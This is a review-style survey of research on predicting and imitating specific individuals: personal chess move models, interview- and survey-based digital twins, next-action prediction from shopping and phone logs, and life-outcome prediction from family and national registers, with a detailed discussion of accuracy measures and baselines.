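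Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, found that models could be used to tell elite chess players apart even though they predicted each player's moves only slightly better than a general model did. Hanna modelled eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, in two ways. With both methods, each player's own model gave that player's moves a higher probability than the other seven models did. But compared with a general model of elite players, it improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 0.01 per move, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the actual move from 40% to a little over 40.3%.

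Hanna also had the models play one another and compared their games with 1,609 real games between the same people, none of which the models had trained on. One of the two methods brought the mix of openings much closer to the real one, and the match was better when each model was assigned to the right player than under any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. But this method did not improve the match in wins, draws and losses. The other method slightly improved the match in both results and openings. With both methods, Hanna used the chess engine Stockfish to make weak moves less likely, so the models were not imitating the players unaided. Most other fields have no tool that can judge actions as reliably.

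### Where the predictions fail

Every model predicts the opening best, because players keep returning to positions they know. By ply 30, almost none of the test positions had appeared in a player's training games, and accuracy was lower. But personal models remained more accurate than Maia throughout the game, so they had learned more than the player's favourite openings. They can predict a person's moves in unfamiliar positions, although the task itself, playing chess, is still a familiar one.

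Mistakes are harder to predict than good moves. When somebody makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move about 25% of the time, roughly half its usual rate. Personal models are more accurate than Maia on moves of every quality, including serious mistakes. Although blunders are hard to predict, they help identify who made them. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only moves that reduced a player's winning chances by more than 10%, their accuracy at identifying players rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. An imitator built from these models would copy somebody's good moves more faithfully than their mistakes, and might make different mistakes.

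McIlroy-Young and colleagues' first attempts at personal models of grandmasters did not produce the same gains, and they suspected this was because the best players choose near-perfect moves, which ordinary engines already predict well. For weak and average players, Maia-3's accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, which Monroe and colleagues attribute to inconsistent play. For very strong players, Maia-3 beat the previous best model without search by up to 5 points, which means that much of the earlier error in predicting their moves was avoidable.

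Monroe and colleagues infer a limit on prediction accuracy for weaker players because larger models bring only small gains, but those models could all lack the same information about the player. The limit isn't a test-retest ceiling, since most positions after the opening occur only once and researchers can rarely see whether a player would make the same choice again.

Move-matching accuracy may also be a poor measure of style, because it gives no credit for a move that the person might well have played but didn't. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) proposed comparing the overall distribution of moves instead. For 16 world champions, adding search to the model made it match fewer moves but brought it closer to the players' style on this measure. However, *Modeling Player-Specific Behaviors in Elite Chess* (Sogliuzzo) reports that the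 measure failed to distinguish players when it compared them in the same positions. The measure had apparently reflected the positions players tended to reach rather than the moves they chose in them.

### Time pressure and thinking time

None of the Maia models takes the clock into account. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026, after its training data ended. It matched 57.5% of moves with the usual Maia exclusions, but 55.5% when they included moves made in time trouble and the fastest types of game.

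They then trained two nearly identical networks and gave only one of them the clock times. That network matched players' moves 0.7 percentage points more often overall, and 2.5 points more often when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. Its moves were also closer to people's in quality. People's moves were on average 1.36 pawns worse than the best move in time trouble, compared with 0.60 when they had plenty of time. In time trouble, the network without clock times played better than people by about 0.15 pawns per move.

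In positions where players were nearly out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the positions the same but gave the network with the clock an unhurried player's clock times, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Some of what had looked like random error was therefore a predictable response to time pressure. A model that imitates a person without knowing how rushed she would have been can likewise act as she would with more time.

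Networks can also predict how long someone will think before moving. A network given the clock was off by 2.3 seconds on average, and one without it by 3.5 seconds. Estimates were better when the network was given the move the person eventually played, because people recapture a piece quickly but hesitate before a risky sacrifice.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, found that players blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, presumably because they spend longest when they don't know what to do. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong players in fast games think longest when the best moves are nearly equal in value, differing by about a tenth of a pawn. The moves players think about longest may also be the hardest for a model to predict, but neither study tested this.

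### What a simpler game reveals about planning

Maia predicts moves without explaining how people find them. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) studied planning with a mobile game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The data contained 82.8 million moves from 1.2 million people, who always moved first against a computer.

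The researchers began with a cognitive model that scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then looks ahead from the most promising moves and discards the poor ones. To imitate lapses of attention, it randomly ignores some patterns on each turn. This model matched 34.9% of human moves, compared with 41.7% for the best neural network. Making the networks larger had almost stopped improving their accuracy, so the researchers used the best one to estimate how much of people's behaviour was predictable.

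The network also helped them find faults in the cognitive model, much as Centaur's predictions helped to improve a theory of how people choose products. Positions where the network predicted people's moves much better than the model did revealed two differences between people and the model:

- People often started in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason.
- The model often missed an opponent's immediate threat to win, which people did not systematically do. It gave the blocking move a low score and discarded it before looking ahead.

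Giving threats their own weight in the score fixed the second problem. This suggests that people notice an immediate danger before they narrow down their options. Together, the two changes improved the negative log-likelihood by 0.03. The network's original lead was 0.30, so nine-tenths of what it had learned beyond the first model remained unexplained.

Early moves were the hardest to predict in this game, whereas in chess they are the easiest. An open board allows many reasonable moves, and players seem to be predictable there only when they have memorised the same openings. As in chess, weaker players were harder to predict than stronger ones. The network used only the position, so it made the same prediction for every player in a given position.

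### Why chess is an easy case

Chess has fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, and both players want to win. The board shows nearly everything relevant to the decision. A model that imitated somebody at work would often have to infer her options and goals. It might also have to predict value judgements, which no engine can score.

Maia4All can work from 20 of a player's games only because it has already learned how players differ by training on thousands of hours of other people's games. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may limit the method in newer fields. They also tried it on writing, using 100 well-documented authors to help a language model learn the style of 30 authors with few surviving texts. With 3,000 tokens of a new author's text, negative log-likelihood per token was 2.724, compared with 2.740 when the model was fitted to the author directly. With 1,000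 tokens, the improvement was only 0.002. These differences are far too small to show that the method can imitate an author.

The chess studies also train and test models on the same task. They show that a player's habits carry over from one position to another, but they don't test whether those habits carry over to anything outside chess.

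## Simulating specific people from interviews and surveys

Each personal chess model learned from thousands of its player's past moves. Few people leave such a record of their decisions at work or in public life, but almost anyone can answer questions about themselves, so researchers usually build digital twins from interviews and surveys.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

The best-known digital twins come from a study of 1,052 Americans that first reported a figure of 85%. The revised version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reports slightly lower figures for the original language model and higher ones for a newer model.

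The researchers recruited a group chosen to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews, following a script from an existing interview study, the American Voices Project, and making up its own follow-up questions. The script covers topics ranging from the person's life story to arrests in the family. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

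The researchers made the twins by prompting a model, without training it. For the first set, they put a person's whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to answer as that person, and asked up to four survey questions at a time. They built a second set from people's survey answers, leaving out any question they were about to ask, and a third set from both sources. For comparison, they also gave the model only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. The table shows how well each version predicted people's second round of answers to the General Social Survey.

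| What the model knew | GPT-4o, retest-relative accuracy | Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy | Claude Opus 5.5, retest-relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 74% | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 83% | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 82% | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |

The retest-relative figures are accuracy divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The revision leaves out 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in much the same words, which probably explains why the figure fell from 85% to 83%.

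The percentages look less impressive next to an average-person baseline. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of people's own consistency. The demographic twins barely improve on that. With Claude Opus 5.5, the interview twins close 10.1 of the 20.2 percentage points between the baseline and people's own consistency, and twins given both interview and survey answers close 13.5, or two-thirds. This is good evidence that a twin can predict how a particular person differs from the average, at least on this survey.

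Some of these predictions require little insight into the person. Park and colleagues estimate that participants state the answers to about one in ten scored questions during the interview, although the interviewer never asks those questions, and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. It fell even less when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so the model seems to gain little from people's phrasing.

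Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*) that a two-hour interview captures nowhere near the whole of a person but seems to be enough for a sense of their attitudes. After collecting the data, Bernstein, Joon Sung Park and Percy Liang founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins and check the results.

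### When money is at stake

The results for economic games were much worse. Participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to cooperate with someone who could profit by betraying them. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between each person's choice and their twin's.

Random choices had an error of 0.39, and the sample average had an error of 0.28. All five kinds of twin had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, with no significant difference between them. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21, so people differ in lasting ways in these games, but the interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict how. Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own responses. Its error was 0.24, which it achieved by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

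Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a model built from self-descriptions could describe someone's principles convincingly and still predict that person's actions no better than it predicts a stranger's. That would be a serious defect in a model meant to reproduce what that person does.

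Each participant saw only one version of each of the five experiments, so the researchers could compare only average effects on people and twins. The order of the effects by size was nearly the same for both, with a correlation of 0.92 for twins built from both sources. But the effects on those twins were a median of 4.9 times as large as the effects on people, and those on the demographic twins were 8.2 times as large. In one experiment, the demographic twins showed a significant effect that people did not. Twins built from richer information avoided that error, but five experiments are too few to show how often they would.

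### Nineteen new studies

The broadest test of digital twins uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected from more than 2,000 Americans. Each person answered over 500 questions in four sessions totalling about two and a half hours. More than half of the questions measured personality, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, reactions to prices, and classic experiments on biased judgement. Each twin's prompt contains the person's complete record, about 128,000 characters. The twins were about 72% accurate on questions held back from the dataset, or 88% of people's retest accuracy.

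In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, the published version of the 19-study test, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) asked whether the twins would do as well on new questions. They invited the same people back for studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. Some of the material had never been published, so the model could not have read about those results. The table shows averages over the 164 outcomes, or slightly fewer where some had no fixed scale or no comparable prediction.

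| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Distance-based accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the accuracy comes from what the model knows about people in general. Adding 500 of a person's answers to the 14 demographic facts did not change accuracy significantly. An earlier version of the paper by Peng and colleagues compared the model's accuracy of 0.748 with a retest accuracy of 0.817, which the same group of people had achieved on other tasks. The ratio is 92%, only slightly higher than the 90% for a model that knows nothing about the person.

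The full record did improve the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The average was still low, at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Some of it may not reflect individual differences, because a model with no information about anyone reached 0.080, probably by responding to differences in the questions that experimenters randomly assigned to people.

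The interview study reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across each person's answers instead of across people, so knowing only the average answers can produce a high correlation. On the personality test, for example, the demographic twins' predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's scores, yet they missed by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as guessing the sample average for everyone. Twins given both the interview and the survey missed by 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people retook the test themselves. Because their error was lower than the sample average's, these twins did predict individual personality, which the correlation alone would not have shown.

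### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people themselves.
- *Stereotyping.* Twins with a full record answered much like twins with only demographic facts.
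- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins knew facts that their humans didn't, and they made fewer errors of reasoning.

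The comparisons behind the first two are weaker evidence than they look, because people's own answers are noisy. On average, the full-record twins' answers differed by 0.132 of the scale from the demographic twins' answers, by 0.175 from those of a model without personal information, and by 0.252 from people's. But people's retest accuracy was 0.817, which means their own answers differed by 0.183 between the two tests. Even a twin that matched this accuracy would be further from its human than the full-record twins were from the demographic twins. The low correlation is better evidence that the twins miss individual differences.

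Some of the distortions also shrink with better information. Park and colleagues tested their own twins of 200 participants for these distortions. Twins given an interview and survey answers matched their person's answers 73% of the time and the generic model's answers 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts matched their person's answers 61% of the time and the generic model's 75% of the time. Differences in accuracy between political groups were no larger than differences in how consistently those groups answered, which suggests that some people are harder to predict because they change their answers more. The twins showed almost no lean towards either party. But their choices in the economic games were still too close to the ones that earn the most money, however much information the model had about the person.

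Hyper-rationality is the most important distortion for imitation, because a model with a complete record of someone's errors could still fail to repeat them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the Twin-2K-500 records with six other language models. People in the dataset had shown 16 measurable effects of biased or intuitive judgement. The best model reproduced 11 of these effects, and the others reproduced between 5 and 7.

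One of the missing effects was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. When asked how many countries Africa has, most twins ignored the irrelevant number and correctly answered 54. Another test described a vaccine that carries some risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse it, apparently because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. If people in this sample refused at the usual rate, at least a third of the twins chose differently from the person they simulated, and nearly all of those twins accepted a vaccine the person would have refused.

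A digital twin that shows a human bias may have learned it from published accounts of that bias. Peng and colleagues tested the tendency to stick with a default option. Twins showed a strong effect in a famous published version of the experiment but none in an unpublished version, where people did show it. A developer who tested a twin only on well-known examples could therefore wrongly conclude that it shares human biases.

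### Why twins lose to the average

Toubia and colleagues found the twins nearly as accurate as people's own retest answers, while the 19 studies found that the twins' answers barely distinguished the same people from one another. Ahn and colleagues reconcile the two findings by comparing the twins with an average-person baseline, which uses no information about the individual. In Toubia's evaluation, the baseline reaches 92.6% of retest accuracy and the twins reach 89.0%.

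The same thing happened in all four datasets. The third row below covers a 2016 American election survey, and the fourth comes from a collection of 210 social science experiments. Accuracy scores run from 0 to 100 and can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
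| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 of the 210 experiments, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The last column shows that the models' predictions contained some information about individuals. In the 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant 10,000 times, and the R² never rose above 0.04%, compared with 4.4% for the real pairing.

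Predictions can contain real information about individuals and still do worse than a guess with none. Suppose that a model gets the average right, that its predictions have a correlation of $r$ with people's answers, and that their standard deviation is $s$ times that of the answers. Its mean squared error, as a multiple of the baseline's, is

$$1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

In the 19 studies, $r$ was about 0.2 and $s$ about 0.6. That gives 1 + 0.36 − 0.24 = 1.12, or 12% more error than the baseline. The model would beat the baseline only if $s$ were less than twice $r$. Its error would be lowest, at 4% below the baseline's, if $s$ were equal to $r$.

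So the twins' predictions vary less than real people do, but more than they should given how little information they contain about each person. The calculation uses squared error, while the accuracy scores in the table use plain distance, and the models also misjudged the averages. But it still shows what a developer could gain by correcting the predictions. Moving every prediction two-thirds of the way towards the average would improve the score, but it would also make each twin behave almost exactly like the average person.

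### How much there was to predict

The twins' poor scores would be expected if people's deviations from the average were mostly noise. Twin-2K-500 can be used to test this because its last session repeated questions from earlier sessions, typically about four weeks later. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these repeated questions to split the variance of the deviations into components, then estimated how much of each stable component the twins predicted. They also estimated how much of each was predicted by people's own earlier answers, which the twins had never seen.

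| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, which is the test-retest ceiling. The twins' R² of 5.3% is about 9% of that ceiling, so noise can't explain most of what they missed. People's own earlier answers were far better predictors than the twins were.

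Nearly nine-tenths of the stable differences between people belong to particular questions, which helps to explain why general descriptions of people add so little.

The twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about whether people supported various policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions from other tasks. Stable differences between people were about equally large in both sets. A record that includes a person's party and political ideology bears directly on whether they support a policy, but it may contain nothing about how they would judge a gamble or a probability. Ahn and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show whether the records lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

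### More information, newer models and more training

Longer records help a little. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 had an R² of 0.1% with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with the full record. No other version that Peng and colleagues released did better, including versions built with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and Ma's six models scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on Toubia's measure of accuracy, so none was meaningfully better than the original twins.

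A stronger model seems to help when the person's record is relevant to the question. The accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview twins rose from 65.7% with GPT-4o to 69.4% with Claude Opus 5.5. Neither Ahn and colleagues nor Zhang and Ma tested a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 on the Twin-2K-500 records, so their results may understate what current models could do with those records.

Further training on human answers made the twins' predictions more varied but less informative about individuals. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, this raised the spread of the twins' predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, which appears to fix the first of the five distortions. But the extra variety had little to do with how the people actually differed. The share of variance the predictions recovered through the person-by-item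 signal fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, and the average answers moved further from people's. In a fine-tuned version of the Twin-2K-500 twins, that share fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. Zhang and Ma found something similar when they adjusted their twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's, which made the predictions worse at telling people apart.

Models do much better when their training covers the questions in the test. Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on 170 of the 210 social science experiments and kept 40 for testing. One version had an R² of 7.6% on the experiments it was trained on and 0.7% on the others. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model without this training, scored 1.5% and 1.8%. The psychology models trained on Psych-101 also gained most on familiar experiments. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did well on the personality test, but its training included that test.

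To estimate how much the records could reveal, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a person and penalises large weights. For each question, it learned from other participants which parts of the record went with higher or lower answers. It reached an R² of 9.0% in the 19 studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not. Still, the results show that the records contain at least two or three times as much information about individuals as the models' predictions used.

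Even so, the regression explained only a quarter of the stable differences in Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues saw a similar limit with XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. Its across-person correlation was still below 0.29 after they trained it on 650 participants' answers to the same question. Better methods might extract more information, but 500 answers chosen to cover the main measures of social science probably contain little about how a person will react to a particular advertisement or news story.

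### Why the interview twins did better

On the General Social Survey, the interview twins were 10 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, while the twins in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets were all less accurate than predicting the average. The newer model explains only part of this difference, since interview twins built with GPT-4o already had a 6-point advantage. The scoring also differed. Answers on the survey were scored by exact match among a few options, so small errors of degree, which lowered the other twins' accuracy, could not arise in the same way.

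The most likely reason is that the questions were closer to the information the model had about the person. A long conversation about a person's work, family, religion and politics covers much of what the General Social Survey asks about. Survey twins were given even more direct information, the person's other answers to the same survey. Other results fit this explanation. The Twin-2K-500 twins did best on policy questions, and interviews didn't improve predictions in the economic games, which they didn't cover. Zhang and Ma also found that a small selection of answers relevant to personality predicted people's personality scores nearly as well as their whole record did.

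If relevance matters most, anyone modeling a particular person should ask her about the kinds of decisions the model will have to predict. That may be practical for a narrow job. A doctor, for example, could work through a few hundred cases like the ones the model would handle. For a model with broad responsibilities, nobody knows in advance which questions to ask. The best predictor in Ahn and colleagues' data was the person's own earlier answer, which doesn't exist for a decision she has never faced.

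### What twins are useful for

Unlike the average-person baseline, a twin can answer a question that nobody has yet asked a human. To estimate how useful this is, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost on real answers to each new question. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Predictions of that quality at almost no cost could be valuable to a researcher choosing which of twenty surveys to run, or to a company that wants to know who is most likely to be interested in a product.

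Many uses need only averages. A pollster estimating support for a policy doesn't need the model to get each person's opinion right, and Ahn and colleagues agree that individual accuracy is unnecessary for such purposes. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers, so the model predicted fairly well which questions would get high answers.

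Individual averages were less reliable, typically missing by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying only about ten people. Adding more twins doesn't reduce this error, because they all share the same model's biases. Users may also find it hard to predict where the errors will be. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments on people and on twins. The experts' range of estimates included the true effect on people in all five experiments, but the effect on twins in only two.

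## Everyday actions and life outcomes outside the laboratory

Interviews and surveys did not help models predict how people shared real money, perhaps because people describe themselves differently from how they act. Records of real behaviour avoid that problem. A phone or web browser can log thousands of a person's actions, and government registers can cover decades of their life. Researchers have used such records to predict what a person will do in the next few seconds and what will happen to them years later.

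### The next action

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used logs from Amazon customers who had agreed to share them. A language model read a simplified version of each web page and all the customer's earlier actions in the session, then predicted whether the customer would click on something, type a search or leave. Any link on the page was a possible answer, and a prediction counted only if it matched the exact button or search words.

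In *OPeRA* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues collected similar data with more detail about each shopper. People installed a browser plugin, shopped on Amazon as usual for four weeks, and answered a survey about their personality and shopping habits. Some also gave an interview. In *Customer-R1* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained a model on these data.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, studied everything that 20 people did on their phones over four weeks. A model converted screenshots into short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. Their system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions, searches its notes on the person's past behaviour, and predicts the next eight actions, which cover about two minutes. There are thousands of possible actions, so another language model scores each prediction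 from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches what the person did. A score of 0.5 means the prediction is mostly right but may get details or the order wrong.

| | Lu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shaikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,526 | 49 | 20 |
| Recorded actions per person | about 66 | about 120 | about 18,000 |
| Best model without training on such data | 11.9% exact | 22.1% exact | 0.27 similarity |
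| Best trained model | 17.3% exact | 39.6% exact | 0.38 similarity |

Neither shopping study gave the model a customer's earlier sessions, so neither shows how much that history would help. Wang and colleagues did test the profile from the survey and interview. The trained model was right 39.6% of the time with the profile and 37.8% without it, a difference of 16 predictions out of 902, which could be chance. With another shopper's profile, accuracy fell to 28.9%. This larger drop means the model had learned to rely on profiles, which is why the wrong one hurt accuracy. The right profile helped more with predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, raising the score from 60 to 79 out of 100, though that test covered only about 90 sessions.

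The phone study is a better test of how much personal history helps. For five people, Shaikh and colleagues compared a model trained on the person's own first two weeks with a model trained on ten other people. The first model scored 0.38 on average and the second 0.26. The first model's test was slightly easier, but that explains little of the gap, because an untrained Gemini model scored 0.24 on that test and 0.22 on the other. The second model could also look up the person's past actions, so the gap understates how much personal history helped. As with chess players, a long record of the same kind of activity improved predictions.

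Even so, only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or more, rising to 25.9% among the tenth of cases where the model was most confident. Some of the errors in all three studies were probably unavoidable. Lu and colleagues point out that people make typos and semi-random clicks that they might not repeat, and nobody can put a shopper back in the same moment to measure how far this inconsistency limits accuracy. The models were also small or are now old, so current ones might do better.

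Shaikh and colleagues have nevertheless released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out. They acknowledge that people who habitually procrastinate may not want a model that helps them do it. An assistant that predicted them more accurately would reproduce the habit more closely.

### How habit raises accuracy

Much of what people do on a computer is repetitive, so a model can score well by predicting more of the same. For example, an office manager might approve 90 of every 100 expense claims and question the other ten. The table compares a predictor that always predicts approval with one that flags suspicious claims.

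| Predictor | Right about her 90 approvals | Right about her 10 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "approve" | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Looks for suspicious claims | 82 | 7 | 89% |

The first predictor is slightly more accurate, but an imitator that used it would approve all ten claims the manager would have stopped. Her approvals are routine, and the company employs her to stop claims like those ten.

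The *F1 score* exposes the difference because it gives no credit for the common case. It combines precision, the share of predicted exceptions that were real, with recall, the share of real exceptions that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The second predictor predicts 15 questions, seven of them correctly, so its precision is 7/15. Its recall is 7/10, and its F1 is 0.56. The first predictor identifies no exceptions, so its F1 is 0.

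The shopping data have the same imbalance. In Wang and colleagues' test, 87% of actions were clicks. One version of their model, trained only by rewarding correct predictions, recognised 94% of the clicks, but it predicted none of the 40 exits and only one of the 76 times people typed something. Overall, it got the type of action right 82% of the time, less than the 87% it would have achieved by always predicting a click.

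In Lu and colleagues' data, 86% of sessions ended without a purchase. Predicting "no purchase" every time would be 86% accurate but have an F1 of 0 for purchases. Predicting a purchase every time would have an F1 of about 0.24, if the test sessions had the same purchase rate. DeepSeek-R1, the best model that wasn't fine-tuned, scored 0.20, and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.34. Models that weren't fine-tuned tended to predict purchases when the real customers gave up and left, perhaps because developers had trained them to complete tasks.

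Among the 20 phone users, training on the person's record helped much more for one with varied habits than for one with repetitive habits. The repetitive user did almost nothing but online surveys. LongNAP, which was trained on the person's record, scored 0.46 for this user, equal to its best result, but Gemini scored 0.42 just from seeing examples of past actions. The other user looked at houses during the day and switched between social media apps at night. For this user, LongNAP scored 0.39 and Gemini 0.24.

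A model that imitates a person should reproduce her habits, but a high average score doesn't show whether it can also predict when she will break them. Shaikh and colleagues did not compare LongNAP with a rule that repeats the person's recent actions, or separately score the moments when the person started something new. Somebody who has been scrolling through a feed for four minutes will often still be scrolling two minutes later, and some of LongNAP's score must come from cases like that.

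### Predicting a teenager's life from childhood

Predictions over several years leave more time for something to interrupt a person's habits. The Fragile Families Challenge tested such predictions using an American study of children born in large cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams received data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for others. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family faced eviction, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

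The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than when guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

A regression with just four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. For evictions, job losses and job training, the errors were large for the families where the event happened and small for the rest, much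 like the errors of the predictor that always outputs "approve".

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose child's grades had been far from the best model's prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\left[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\right] = E\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\right] + E\left[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\right]$$

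Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is everything recorded about the child and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. The first part is *irreducible error*, which exists because children with identical records turn out differently. The second is *learning error*, the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for children with that record. If two children with the same record get grades of 2 and 3, the best possible prediction for both is 2.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 has an average squared error of 0.29, of which 0.04 is learning error.

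The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but after the last data collection before age 15, her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles normally attended online school in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but during the term whose grades were being predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Other causes existed earlier, but the survey missed them or recorded them too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning.

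These explanations are easier to find afterwards than they would have been to predict from, because many children lose a parent or play too many video games without their grades collapsing. Recording more facts about each family also makes learning harder unless the number of families grows too. The 2023 working-paper version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, gives the example of a model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between every pair, which has 500,500 numbers to estimate, whereas the Challenge had 2,121 families to learn from.

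Lundberg and colleagues suggest in the working paper that prediction might be easier over very short periods, such as a day, or where an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. The second case describes habit. The phone results suggest that a short period isn't enough by itself to make prediction easy, at least when the model has to choose among thousands of possible actions.

Most of the Challenge's outcomes also aren't things a person decides to do. An imitator acting for Bella could observe her situation at the time, so it would need to know how she would respond to her father's death but wouldn't need to foresee it. The results matter more for an imitator that runs for years without new data about her, because events would have changed her and the imitator would still be copying who she was when the data ended.

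### Whole-population records

One response to these results is to collect far more data. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) applied a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to Danish national registers, treating each life as a sequence of events. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks.

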